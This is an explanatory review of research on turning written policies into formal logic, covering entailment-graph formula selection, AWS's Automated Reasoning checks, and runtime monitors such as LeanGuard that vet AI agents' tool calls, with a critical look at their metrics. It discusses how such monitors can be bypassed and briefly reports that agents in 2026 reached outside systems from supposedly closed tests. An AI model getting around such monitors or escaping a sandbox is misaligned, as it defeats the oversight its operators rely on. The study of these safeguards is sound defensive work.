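### Ordering candidate formulas by strength

Acar and Goldweber also generate several formulas for a rule, but they compare how strict the formulas are, not just whether they agree. One formula is stronger than another if it entails the other but is not entailed by it. A company enforcing a rule needs a sufficient formula, which permits only what complies with the rule and may be stricter than the rule. A customer relying on the rule needs a necessary formula, which is true whenever the rule is satisfied and may be weaker than the rule.

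Their main example is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes four formulas:

| Candidate | What every payment request must have |
|---|---|
| TLS and token | Mutual TLS, in which both computers present certificates, and a signed token that authorizes payments |
| TLS and address | Mutual TLS and an approved network address |
| TLS | Mutual TLS |
| Credential | Any valid credential, such as a key, token or certificate |

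The third formula, for instance, is ∀r (PaymentRequest(r) → MutualTLS(r)). A solver arranges the four formulas in an entailment graph without using the English sentence. Arrows run from stronger formulas to weaker ones, so "TLS and token" and "TLS and address" both point to "TLS", which points to "Credential" because a certificate is a credential.

Two searches then compare the graph with the rule. The first looks for the weakest sufficient formula and starts from the strongest candidates. Suppose u is sufficient and v is a weaker formula below it. Everything v permits either satisfies u or belongs to the extra cases:

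v ∧ ¬u

The cases that satisfy u are already known to comply, so v is sufficient exactly when the cases that satisfy v but not u also comply. The program asks a language model only about these cases. For example, to weaken "TLS and token" to "TLS", it asks whether a service still complies if all requests use mutual TLS but some lack the token. If the answer is yes, the search moves to the weaker formula.

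The second search looks for the strongest necessary formula and starts from the weakest candidates. If the rule guarantees v, it also guarantees a stronger formula u exactly when it guarantees:

v → u

The language model answers this question too, and the search moves up if the answer is yes.

### Reading the ambiguity off the gap

The model also receives a description of the context, which can change the result. Suppose the service handles card payments on an open network, where no list of approved addresses could cover all legitimate customers. A card industry standard also requires proof that each request is authorized for payments. The first search can't go below "TLS and token", and the second climbs up to meet it there, so the context has settled what "authenticated" means.

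Suppose instead that the context only requires two independent layers of authentication. "TLS and token" and "TLS and address" are then both sufficient, and neither can be weakened to "TLS" alone. In the paper's example, the second search stops at "TLS", because the rule requires some second layer without specifying which. The gap between the results is itself a formula, the ambiguity residue. It combines the necessary formulas with the negation of the sufficient ones:

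TLS ∧ ¬Token ∧ ¬Address

Token means every request has the signed token, and Address means every request comes from an approved address. The residue therefore describes a service where all requests use mutual TLS, but at least one lacks a token and at least one, perhaps a different one, comes from an unapproved address. The company can then ask the rule's author whether the second layer has to be a token or an approved address, or whether another mechanism would do.

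The residue covers every case the candidates leave undecided, which may include cases that aren't ambiguous. For example, a service with only mutual TLS also satisfies the formula above, although it clearly has just one layer. Generating more candidates can shrink the residue but never enlarge it.

Another example comes from Amazon's own rules, one of which requires all methods of a programming interface to have logging enabled. The language model wrote ten formulas, which fell into four groups of equivalent formulas. The four formulas in the largest group meant "if there are any methods, they all have logging". The three in the next group meant "there is at least one method, and all methods have logging". The two meanings differ only when there are no methods. The first allows this case, just as the refund formula allows an airline that never pays anyone. Amazon treats a configuration without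 any logging as a violation, so using the most common formula would have let violations through.

### Results on cloud security rules

Acar and Goldweber tested their method on 64 rules for Amazon's cloud services. For 44 of them, all the candidate formulas were equivalent, so any method of choosing gives the same result. For the other 20, an expert picked the correct formula after the researchers deployed compliant and non-compliant configurations to see which ones the service accepted.

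They compared the graph with two other ways to choose a formula. A majority vote takes one from the largest group. In universal self-consistency, a language model is given all the candidates and picks the most consistent one. They also removed the graph and asked the same model to judge separately whether each candidate was sufficient.

| Method | Matches the expert | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No formula |
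|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Same model, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The graph was safe in all 20 cases, while the majority vote was unsafe in 25% of them and self-consistency in 10%. Without the graph, the same model was unsafe in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. This suggests that the narrow questions about extra cases are easier to answer correctly than one broad question about a whole formula.

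The test is small, however. No failures in 20 cases shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 17%, so the difference between the graph and self-consistency could be chance. The table also doesn't cover the 44 rules with only one candidate meaning. If the language model misread one of those rules the same way every time, the graph could not reveal the error.

A larger study, which added altered versions of the rules, had 152 statements whose candidate formulas differed. A language model reviewed the graph's choices and flagged 13, which the researchers inspected by hand. In three cases, the model had wrongly accepted a step and the chosen formula was unsafe. In the other ten, none of the candidates was sufficient.

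The researchers count those ten as cases where the method gave no answer, which makes 149 of the 152 results safe, or 98%. The full algorithm first checks whether the strongest candidates are sufficient, and it should report failure if none is. But the program they tested skipped this check and assumed the candidates were sufficient, so it returned insufficient formulas in these ten cases too, and only the later review caught them. Counting them as errors gives 13 unsafe results, or about 9%. There may be more, because nobody inspected the choices that the reviewing model didn't flag.

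### The judgement behind the proof

Acar and Goldweber prove that if the language model never accepts a false step, every formula the first search returns is safe to enforce and every formula the second returns is safe to rely on. Lean has checked the proofs. Poor candidates don't break this guarantee, but they can make the formulas too strict to be convenient or too weak to be informative. Wrongly rejecting a step has no worse effect, because it only stops the search early.

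The proof assumes that the model never gives a wrong "yes", but whether a "yes" is wrong depends on what the English means. The paper states, "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence". In the example with two layers, the language model accepts that the rule guarantees mutual TLS, which is questionable because a signed token and an approved address seem to be two independent layers without it. If so, a customer could wrongly believe that the service uses mutual TLS, even though the search followed every step of the algorithm.

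The program asks each question five times and moves only if most answers are yes. In the 20-case study, all five answers agreed for 86% of the questions. But a model can repeat the same misreading five times. Claude Opus 4.6, which answered the questions, also wrote the candidates and reviewed the results of the larger study.

Acar and Goldweber therefore measured the model's errors separately. In the 20 cases, the model had accepted 30 steps. A solver confirmed 22 of them and found one wrong, which didn't affect the final choice. The solver couldn't decide the other seven because they depended on facts that nobody had formalized. It also needed a formula in place of the English rule, so the researchers used the expert's and assumed it was a correct translation.

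## Checking a model's answers against a formalised policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a product that tests a chatbot's draft answers against a company's written policy. It first translates the policy into formal rules, which people can inspect and correct before anyone relies on them. It then translates each draft answer into logic, and an SMT solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the product's design and tests in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, which first appeared in November 2025.

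### From a document to a formal policy

The first stage happens once for each policy document:

1. A program cuts the document into passages, and a language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can formalise.
2. The model declares variables for these statements and writes the rules. Each variable has a type, such as number or truth value, and a description in English. If a rule is malformed, the program sends it back to the model with the error message.
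3. The program merges variables that seem to mean the same thing, renames different variables that share a name, and combines all the rules.

The descriptions are the written labels for predicates that most translation systems leave out.

People can then vet the result. The software warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules. It also displays each rule in stylized English, using fixed templates so that no language model can introduce a mistake. Reviewers can write test questions with the verdicts they expect, or have the solver generate situations for them to judge. If a reviewer disagrees with the solver about a generated situation, the fault must be in the rules, because this test doesn't involve translating an answer.

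Vetting gets harder as policies get longer. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. An and colleagues acknowledge that manual inspection is difficult when many rules interact.

### Three translations and a verdict

In the second stage, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion that she can enter. The solver then compares the translations and gives "if P, then C" a confidence score, which is the share of the three translations that imply it without contradicting P. By default, all three must do so.

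With M for the rules of the policy, the main verdicts are as follows. The examples use the airline's rule Refund(x) → Cancelled(x).

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M contradicts P | "Since we refunded your flight, which took off, ..." |
| Invalid | M and P together rule out C | "Your flight took off, so you will get a refund" |
| Valid | M and P together imply C | "Your flight took off, so you will not get a refund" |
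| Satisfiable | M and P allow both C and its opposite | "Your flight was cancelled, so you will get a refund" |
| Ambiguous | The translations disagree | "It was cancelled", where "it" may be the flight or the booking |

The fourth answer is satisfiable but not valid, because "only if" introduces a necessary condition, and meeting it doesn't guarantee a refund. The solver has to test for "impossible" first, since every conclusion follows from a contradiction and would otherwise count as valid. The checker can also report that a text is too complex or doesn't fit the policy's variables.

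Each verdict comes with an explanation. For valid, invalid and impossible answers, it lists the rules responsible. For satisfiable answers, it describes one situation where the answer is true and one where it is false.

### A senior with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented policy for a park:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a processing fee of $10.
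- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission with credits. Each credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells them in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
- A tax of 10% applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that she doesn't have enough. With credits, her admission is $38.125, so she may pay up to about $19.06 of it in credits. Since credits come in fives, she can use at most 15.

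| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash payment at the gate | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | – | $9.00 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

She can therefore get in with six cents left over. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the chatbot's answer, both approved it. Each correctly calculated $35.75, but dismissed credits because of the lower discount without calculating how much they would save.

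The checker returns "satisfiable" because the answer is true if she buys no credits and false if she buys 15. Most people would call the answer wrong, since she asked whether she can visit and she is free to buy credits. The checker is more lenient because the formal policy treats her choice as a missing fact. The checker still does not approve the answer, and its explanation cites the credits.

The verdict also depends on how the tax rule is translated. An and colleagues apply the tax to the money she spends, but "final expense" could also mean the final admission fee. The tax on $38.125 would then be $3.81, and visiting with credits would cost $35.94. Neither way of paying would fit her budget, so "not enough" would be valid.

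### Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions

For their main test, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents in which many of the answers hold only under stated conditions. They made faulty answers by removing a condition, reversing a yes or no, or merging contradictory answers. The adapted set had 377 correct answers and 186 that the checker should not approve, including 14 to questions that the documents don't answer. They ran the checker on all 563 items three times, using formal policies that nobody had vetted.

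| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

These counts give three quite different impressions of the checker:

Soundness rate = 1 − 10 / 1,689 = 99.4%

Precision = 169 / 179 = 94.4%

Recall = 169 / 1,131 = 14.9%

The soundness rate, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, is high partly because the checker approves so few answers. About 1 in 18 of its "valid" verdicts was wrong, and it failed to approve 85% of the correct answers.

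The soundness rate means little without the recall and the share of answers that are wrong. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67% on this test but 99% with a chatbot that is wrong only 1% of the time.

The sample also leaves some doubt about whether the rate exceeds 99%. Because each item was run three times, as few as four items could account for all ten wrong approvals. Even if the 1,689 decisions were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 98.9% to 99.7%.

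AWS's advertising is harder to reconcile with these results. AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeats the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In the paper's test, only the soundness rate was close to 99%. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

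### Why the researchers prefer the soundness rate

An and colleagues say they chose their measure because of what customers told them. A company whose chatbot handles thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. Precision instead measures how far an approved answer can be trusted. They concede that their measure rewards a checker for withholding approval, so they also report recall. They consider low recall acceptable because the chatbot can revise an answer that fails the check, or a member of staff can take over.

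This makes sense from the company's side. A customer who acts on an approved answer has more reason to care about precision, which depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day, 950 of them correct, and the checker's error rates are the same as in the test. The checker would approve about 142 correct answers and one wrong one, so an approved answer would be very reliable. But it would also send back 857 answers, 808 of them correct. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the answers it sends back.

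### Model judges and LINC

The researchers ran other methods on the same items. The simplest is a model judge that reads the document and gives a verdict directly. LINC, an earlier system, makes a new translation of the document and the answer into first-order logic for every question. It gets several translations from one model and uses the most common verdict.

| Method | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall | Wrong approvals |
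|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 10 |
| Amazon's checker, two of three agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 14 |
| Amazon's checker, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 27 |
| Judge, three unanimous votes | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 30 |
| Judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 49 |
| LINC | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 1 |

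LINC had the best soundness rate and precision, but it approved only 76 answers and failed to process 696 of the 1,689. Amazon's checker failed to process five. The researchers required a soundness rate of at least 99% and compared the methods that met it by recall, which puts their own product first.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge with extended reasoning, looks much better on the other measures. It approved 622 correct answers, nearly four times as many as Amazon's checker. Its approvals were slightly less reliable, but the difference in precision is small enough to be due to chance.

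One way to compare them fairly is to discard the judge's approvals at random until it has as many wrong ones as Amazon's checker. Discarding about four-fifths of them would leave roughly 10 wrong approvals and 127 correct ones. Amazon's checker approved 169 correct answers with the same number of errors, so it does better than the judge with random discards. But much of its lead in soundness rate comes from approving fewer answers.

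In a separate comparison, the three-vote judge was also more cautious when given the formal rules instead of the original document. The change raised its soundness rate from 98.3% to 98.9% and lowered its recall from 29.0% to 24.7%.

### Several hours with an airline's refund policy

To find out how much vetting helps, An and colleagues formalised Ryanair's refund policy and had people revise the result, which took several person-hours. Some of the work was finding rules that contradicted each other. The document begins by ruling out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions much later. The language model had missed the connection and written, in effect:

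Operated(x) ∧ ¬Travelled(x) → ¬Refundable(x)

DeniedBoarding(x) → Refundable(x)

If the airline turned a passenger away at the gate and the flight left without her, the first rule denies her a refund and the second grants her one. The checker therefore returned "impossible" for a correct answer about such a passenger. The reviewers traced the verdict to the two rules, and adding the exception to the first rule removes the conflict.

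Other problems came from ambiguities in the policy itself, which only the airline can resolve. The policy offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify. It also leaves open what happens if someone dies on the day of travel rather than before it.

Vetting the rules raised recall from 25% to 45.5%, which means the checker still didn't approve 24 of the 44 correct answers. Vetting also reduced wrong approvals from two to none, but only 18 items should have failed the check, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 19%. The whole test had only 62 items, and the reviewers had run some of them during vetting, holding back about a third.

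### Revising answers until they pass

Low recall matters less if the chatbot can repair its answers. In a test on the vetted policies of six businesses, a language model used the checker's explanations to rewrite the answers that had failed. Over three rounds, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46%. On the unvetted policies from the main test, the share rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten.

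The explanations worked best for answers with a clear fault. Within five rounds, 83% of invalid answers and 69% of satisfiable ones became valid, compared with 25% of ambiguous ones. None of the impossible ones did, because rewriting an answer can't fix contradictory rules.

These shares are based on the checker's own verdicts, so they include any wrong approvals. Repeated checks also give a wrong answer more chances to pass. The checker wrongly approved 1.8% of the faulty answers in the main test. At that rate, an answer that stayed wrong through ten independent checks would have about a one-in-six chance of passing at least once. The best evidence that this is not a serious problem comes from the 14 questions that the documents don't answer. After up to ten revisions, Amazon's checker had approved an answer to one of them, while the four other methods tested had each approved answers to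 between 9 and 14.

### True premises and blocked answers

A valid verdict means that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the checker doesn't test whether the premises are true. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a student who says he can submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the checker may find his argument valid. The company is therefore responsible for grounding the premises in fact.

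The checker only reports its findings, so the company has to write the program that withholds an answer. A newer AWS service, Greenlight, blocks an AI agent's action if the action breaks a formal policy, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

The checker also has practical limits. It takes 5 to 15 seconds per check on average and supports only US English. Tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalise without human help. The documentation warns that the checker does not protect against manipulated input, since it analyses whatever text it receives.

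An and colleagues add that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots really make. Outsiders can't easily check this because the altered collection is not public. All but one of the researchers work at AWS, which sells the product, and no independent test of it seems to have appeared. Peter van der Putten, an AI researcher at Leiden University and the software company Pegasystems, commented on the tool in ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* when AWS announced the preview in 2024. He expected it to be useful in narrow fields with known rules, but not as a general solution to false answers.

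### Does a solver make the guarantee certain?

The main argument for formal checking is that a model judge can't guarantee anything. *FormalJudge* (2026) calls it a basic flaw to have one probabilistic system supervise another, and proposes using solvers instead. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, agree that with a learned judge "soundness becomes probabilistic". They argue that using a language model to translate for a solver avoids this problem, because every output still has to pass a sound check. AWS made a similar claim in its 2024 announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, saying that the tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy".

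The argument works for Sudoku, the main example used by Kong and colleagues, because people fixed the rules long ago and the solver rejects any bad grid the network proposes. In Amazon's checker, language models also write the rules and the statement that the solver tests. If they leave out an exception or misread a "not", the solver produces a valid proof of the wrong statement. Unless the solver malfunctioned or the test's labels were wrong, all ten wrong approvals in the main test came from errors in translating natural language into logic.

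Singh, Ganguly and colleagues at AWS and Case Western Reserve University studied this kind of error in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026). They prove that if a right and a wrong formula receive the same verdict, no score based on the verdict alone can tell them apart, which is almost true by definition. Their remedy is a language model trained to recognise faithful translations. It ranked a random correct formula above a random wrong one about 96% of the time, but only 64% on LogicNLI, a collection written in a different logical style. Because this model is also learned, its assessments are probabilistic too.

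Agreement among three translators doesn't make the result certain either. With a single translation, Amazon's checker made 27 wrong approvals in 558 opportunities. If three translators had each made errors independently at that rate, we would expect all three to be wrong together less than once in the test, but it happened ten times. One likely reason is that all three translations use the same formal policy, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake in it. Another is that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models did worse than the best single model.

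*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) suggests combining the two kinds of checker. Model judges still assess meaning, but a rejection by a mechanical check always overrides their approval. A company using Amazon's checker would have to decide which verdicts count as rejections. Treating every verdict except "valid" as a rejection would have blocked 85% of the correct answers in the main test.

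The objection to learned judges therefore applies to Amazon's checker too, but people can do more about its errors. When a reviewer corrects a rule, the correction applies to every later answer, while a learned judge interprets the whole policy again each time. The checker can still mistranslate an answer after the rules have been vetted. A company can avoid that risk where the facts and the decision are fields in a form, because an ordinary program can then pass them to the solver without interpreting any sentences.

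## Enforcing formal rules on an agent's actions

A language model already fills in a kind of form when it uses other software. Developers call such a model an agent and each of its requests a tool call. To pay a refund, the airline's agent might output refund(booking = "K7Q2", amount = 120), and a program would send this request to the payment service.

Rules about tool calls are easier to ground than rules about prose. The tool's name comes from a fixed list, so a program can recognise a refund however the agent describes it to the customer. The amount is a number, which the program can compare with a limit. The booking code identifies a record in the airline's database, where the program can check whether the flight was cancelled. A reply such as "Don't worry, we'll make this right" contains no tool name, amount or booking code, and people could disagree about whether it promises a refund.

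As Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through its tool calls. A monitor should therefore check those calls just before they run.

### Which written rules become checks

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. They found that 85% stated no rules precise enough to verify. They then judged, for each rule in three agents' policies, whether ordinary code could enforce it.

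| Agent | Rules | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 51 | 42 |
| In-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records assistant (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 |

That makes 93 of 126 rules, or 74%. Nearly all need only a simple check, such as comparing the customer's name with the name on a ticket before cancelling it. Only five, all medical, need a rule about the order of events or the flow of information. The medical policy is less realistic than the other two because language models wrote it for the study.

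Code can't enforce rules about tone or against making up information. Rules that need common sense are also hard to enforce in code, such as "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it." Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that, but it is a different rule, because the tool would stay blocked for a customer who explicitly asks in other words, such as "I want money for the night I spent at the gate".

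### How LeanGuard decides

LeanGuard is a monitor with rules written in Lean, the proof assistant. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe it in *LEANGUARD*. It handles each tool call in four steps:

1. It intercepts the call before the tool receives it.
2. An adapter, which is ordinary software written for the application, looks up the relevant facts in the company's database. The monitor also keeps a journal of earlier events. Nothing the agent claims counts as evidence.
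3. The monitor evaluates the rules on these facts.
4. If the rules allow the call, the monitor records it in the journal and then runs the tool. Otherwise it returns a denial.

The order within the fourth step matters when a payment service doesn't respond, because the agent may retry a refund that went through. The journal already contains the first attempt, so a rule against second refunds will block the retry.

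Rules can refer to the journal with three operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS | True at the last relevant event | The agent's last action on this order was to look it up |
| ONCE | True at some earlier event | A supervisor approved this refund |
| SINCE | True continuously since some event | The customer has stayed logged in since she entered her password |

A monitor can always evaluate such rules because, at the moment of the call, the journal contains everything they refer to. "Hold the refund until a supervisor approves it" becomes Pay(x) → ONCE Approve(x) under the weak reading of "until".

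There are three kinds of rule. A permit marks a call as belonging to an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition rules the call out. With p for the permits that apply to a call, r for the requirements and f for the prohibitions, LeanGuard decides as follows:

allow ↔ (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ) ∧ no errors

At least one permit must hold, so the monitor denies any call that no rule permits. The last condition covers missing or malformed data. Suppose a refund requires ¬Refunded(x), meaning that the customer has not yet had a refund, and the payment record for the booking is missing. A poorly written program might treat the missing record as "false" and pay her, whereas LeanGuard denies the call.

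### An exchange that needs the customer's consent

In an example by Sankar and colleagues, an agent proposes to exchange an item that a customer bought online. It would charge the price difference to a gift card that isn't on her account, and it hasn't asked her.

| Rule | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Permit: the tool is one that retail agents may use | True | True |
| Requirement: the customer has logged in and owns the order | True | True |
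| Requirement: the agent has read the order's status, and the order has arrived | True | True |
| Requirement: the payment method is on her account | False | True |
| Requirement: she has confirmed this exact exchange | False | True |
| Decision | Deny | Allow |

The retail policy has no prohibitions, so that part of the formula is empty. LeanGuard denies the first call because two requirements are false. It can also return the names of the failed rules and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". After the customer confirms on a separate screen, the agent sends a corrected call.

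Her confirmation applies only to this order, this item and this payment, and it works only once. If the agent changed the payment method afterwards, it would have to ask her again.

### What the proof covers

Sankar and colleagues gave the rule language a formal semantics in Lean. They proved that for every policy and every history, the program allows a call only if the formula above is true under that semantics. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so individual calls need no proof. This proof is about the code that runs, unlike the theorem about monitors, which gives the conditions under which an exact monitor can exist.

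One assumption behind the guarantee about real refunds and exchanges is that the observations are true, because LeanGuard can't detect a mistake in the airline's records.

The other assumption is that every consequential call passes through the monitor. *VIGIL* (2026) uses the established term "reference monitor" for a trusted component that mediates such operations and that nothing can bypass. AI agents showed why this assumption matters in 2026, when they reached outside systems from tests their developers had thought were closed off.

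Xiao and colleagues write some assumptions into the policy. In one of their examples, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit, provided that a separate service supplies valid authorisation data. If the service fails, their monitor blocks the call and reports a fault in the environment instead of a violation by the agent. This helps engineers find the cause, but only for assumptions that a program can test, and the monitor cannot report calls that bypass it.

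Customer consent is a weak point in LeanGuard's tests. The proof does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the customer-service tests, a separate language model stood in for the confirmation screen and judged from the dialogue whether the customer had agreed. The program could look up who owned the order, but consent, the most important predicate in the example, still depended on a language model's judgment.

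The proof also can't show that the Lean rules faithfully translate the written policy. A language model drafted the 45 rules for the customer-service tests, and people corrected them by hand.

### Results with five models

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted 278 tasks from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of a shop, an airline or a telecom company.

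| | No monitor | LeanGuard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Episodes flagged by a model judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The researchers counted violations using LeanGuard's own rules, so the counts of zero follow from the design. These counts confirm that the software worked, but they are not independent evidence that the rules are right.

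The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 episodes, or 2%. In most of them, the agent acted too early, for example before identifying the customer, or acted on something in the wrong state. There were probably more such calls, because the recordings made without LeanGuard contain no consent records to check. Other tests have the same problem, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether recorded benchmark runs contain enough information to evaluate rules that span several steps.

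Denials without feedback lowered the share of completed tasks by 3.8 points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Denials with feedback lowered it by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. With feedback, completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in the retail tasks but rose slightly in the other two areas. A repeated test with one of the models also found the largest loss in retail, from 86.9% to 75.0%.

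Hong and colleagues, by contrast, report that their checks maintained or improved task completion on all three benchmarks. They suggest this is because a blocked agent gets a clear error message and can try a permitted alternative. LeanGuard's results partly fit this explanation. Feedback reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents also more often met the missing requirement and completed the action, but only for 9.1% of denied actions, compared with 5.5% after a bare denial.

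Lean can also search for a corrected call. Of 1,613 denials, 252 were due to wrong values in the call, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. For 88 of these, the search found a small change and proved that the policy allows the corrected call, usually within a few milliseconds. The researchers ran this search only on recorded calls, so no agent received the corrections. The customer also may not want the corrected call, even if it complies with the policy.

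### The episodes the judge still flagged

The judge, the largest of the five Qwen models, checked executed calls against the benchmark's written policy, including rules that nobody had put into Lean. With LeanGuard and no feedback, it flagged 85 calls in 75 episodes, which gives the 5.6% figure. LeanGuard had allowed all 85 calls. Sankar and colleagues sorted them by the violation the judge reported, and the last column gives the likely explanations.

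| Objection | Calls | Where the fault may lie |
|---|---|---|
| No consent, although the journal contained a confirmation | 33 | The judge or the consent record |
| A decision that rested on records the judge could not see | 15 | The judge |
| A transfer to a human member of staff | 12 | A missing rule or the judge |
| No consent, where the Lean policy requires none | 11 | A missing rule or the judge |
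| The order in which the agent handled requests | 9 | The judge, since the written policy has no such rule |
| Other | 5 | Unclear |

The flagged episodes are therefore weak evidence about missing rules. Transfers to staff and unrequired consent account for 23 of the 85 calls, so roughly a quarter may point to something the Lean policy omits. The researchers also found an omission when they audited the episodes with feedback. The Lean policy lacked the written policy's limit on the total mobile data a customer can add.

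Some of the judge's errors occurred because it had no access to the record showing that the customer's phone was abroad, so it flagged agents for switching on roaming.

The largest group is harder to interpret because the judge may have misread the conversation, or the model that stood in for the confirmation screen may have recorded consent the customer never gave. The audit found some faulty records of this kind, including an approval that left out the customer's payment limit. When a record is faulty, LeanGuard applies the correct rule to false information.

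The true rate of violations could also be higher than 5.6%, because the judge may have missed some. The judge graded its own episodes too, which makes the comparison between models less reliable.

### The cost of a read-only policy

The researchers also used DTap, a benchmark that mixes harmless tasks with attempts to manipulate the agent. Here the policy let agents read public data and the customer's own records, but not change anything. The share of harmless tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

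Completion of harmless tasks stayed at about 75% in telecom, where such tasks rarely involve a change. It fell from 67% to zero in travel and from 87% to zero in finance, because no agent could book a trip or place a trade.

Of the 1,918 harmless cases that agents solved only without LeanGuard, 992 were medical tasks in which LeanGuard had refused to register the patient. Another 810 needed some other change that nobody had authorised. Excluding the medical tasks, completion fell from 60.2% to 24.3% with LeanGuard.

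These figures depend mostly on the policy, since the same monitor would block fewer harmless tasks under a more permissive one. The drop in successful direct manipulation, from 57.9% of attempts to 5.9%, also depends on the policy. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy permitting useful changes would protect less.

LeanGuard allowed no tool calls that changed anything in the 289 manipulated episodes that still ended in harm. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a wrong amount for a bill, which a monitor that checks only tool calls cannot catch.

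LeanGuard also stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands, which tell a computer to run whatever the agent has written. A shell command has a name and an argument like any other tool call, but the argument is a program, and no method can predict the effects of every program. Tool calls are easy to constrain only if each tool does something specific.

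### Who writes the rules

Other systems divide the work of writing and checking rules differently. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small rule language in which users or a language model can write checks. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a language model to translate an agent's instructions into Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may do what. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) also generates Cedar policies, but a reviewer first approves the meaning of each requirement.

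| System | Who writes the rules | What a program or proof checks |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | A language model drafts them and people correct them | The program that applies the rules follows their formal semantics |
| AgentSpec | People or a language model | The rules are well formed |
| Mondl and colleagues | A language model | The rules are well formed, don't contradict each other and can have an effect |
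| AutoCedar | A language model, after a reviewer has approved small parts | The whole policy agrees with the approved parts |

An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, a check and a response. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, who is her son but shares his name with a colleague. The rule could be:

- Trigger: the agent is about to transfer money.
- Check: the recipient is not a verified family member.
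- Response: ask the user to confirm.

The response can also be to stop, take a preset action, or have the language model reconsider. If the model reconsiders, the outcome again depends on the model. Wang and colleagues define exactly what a rule does but do not prove that their program follows the definition.

With hand-written rules, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in the test. It completed 54.3% of the safe tasks, compared with 58.6% without the rules. The checks took only a few milliseconds. Hand-written rules also prevented violations in all eight test scenarios for a self-driving car, while rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did so in five.

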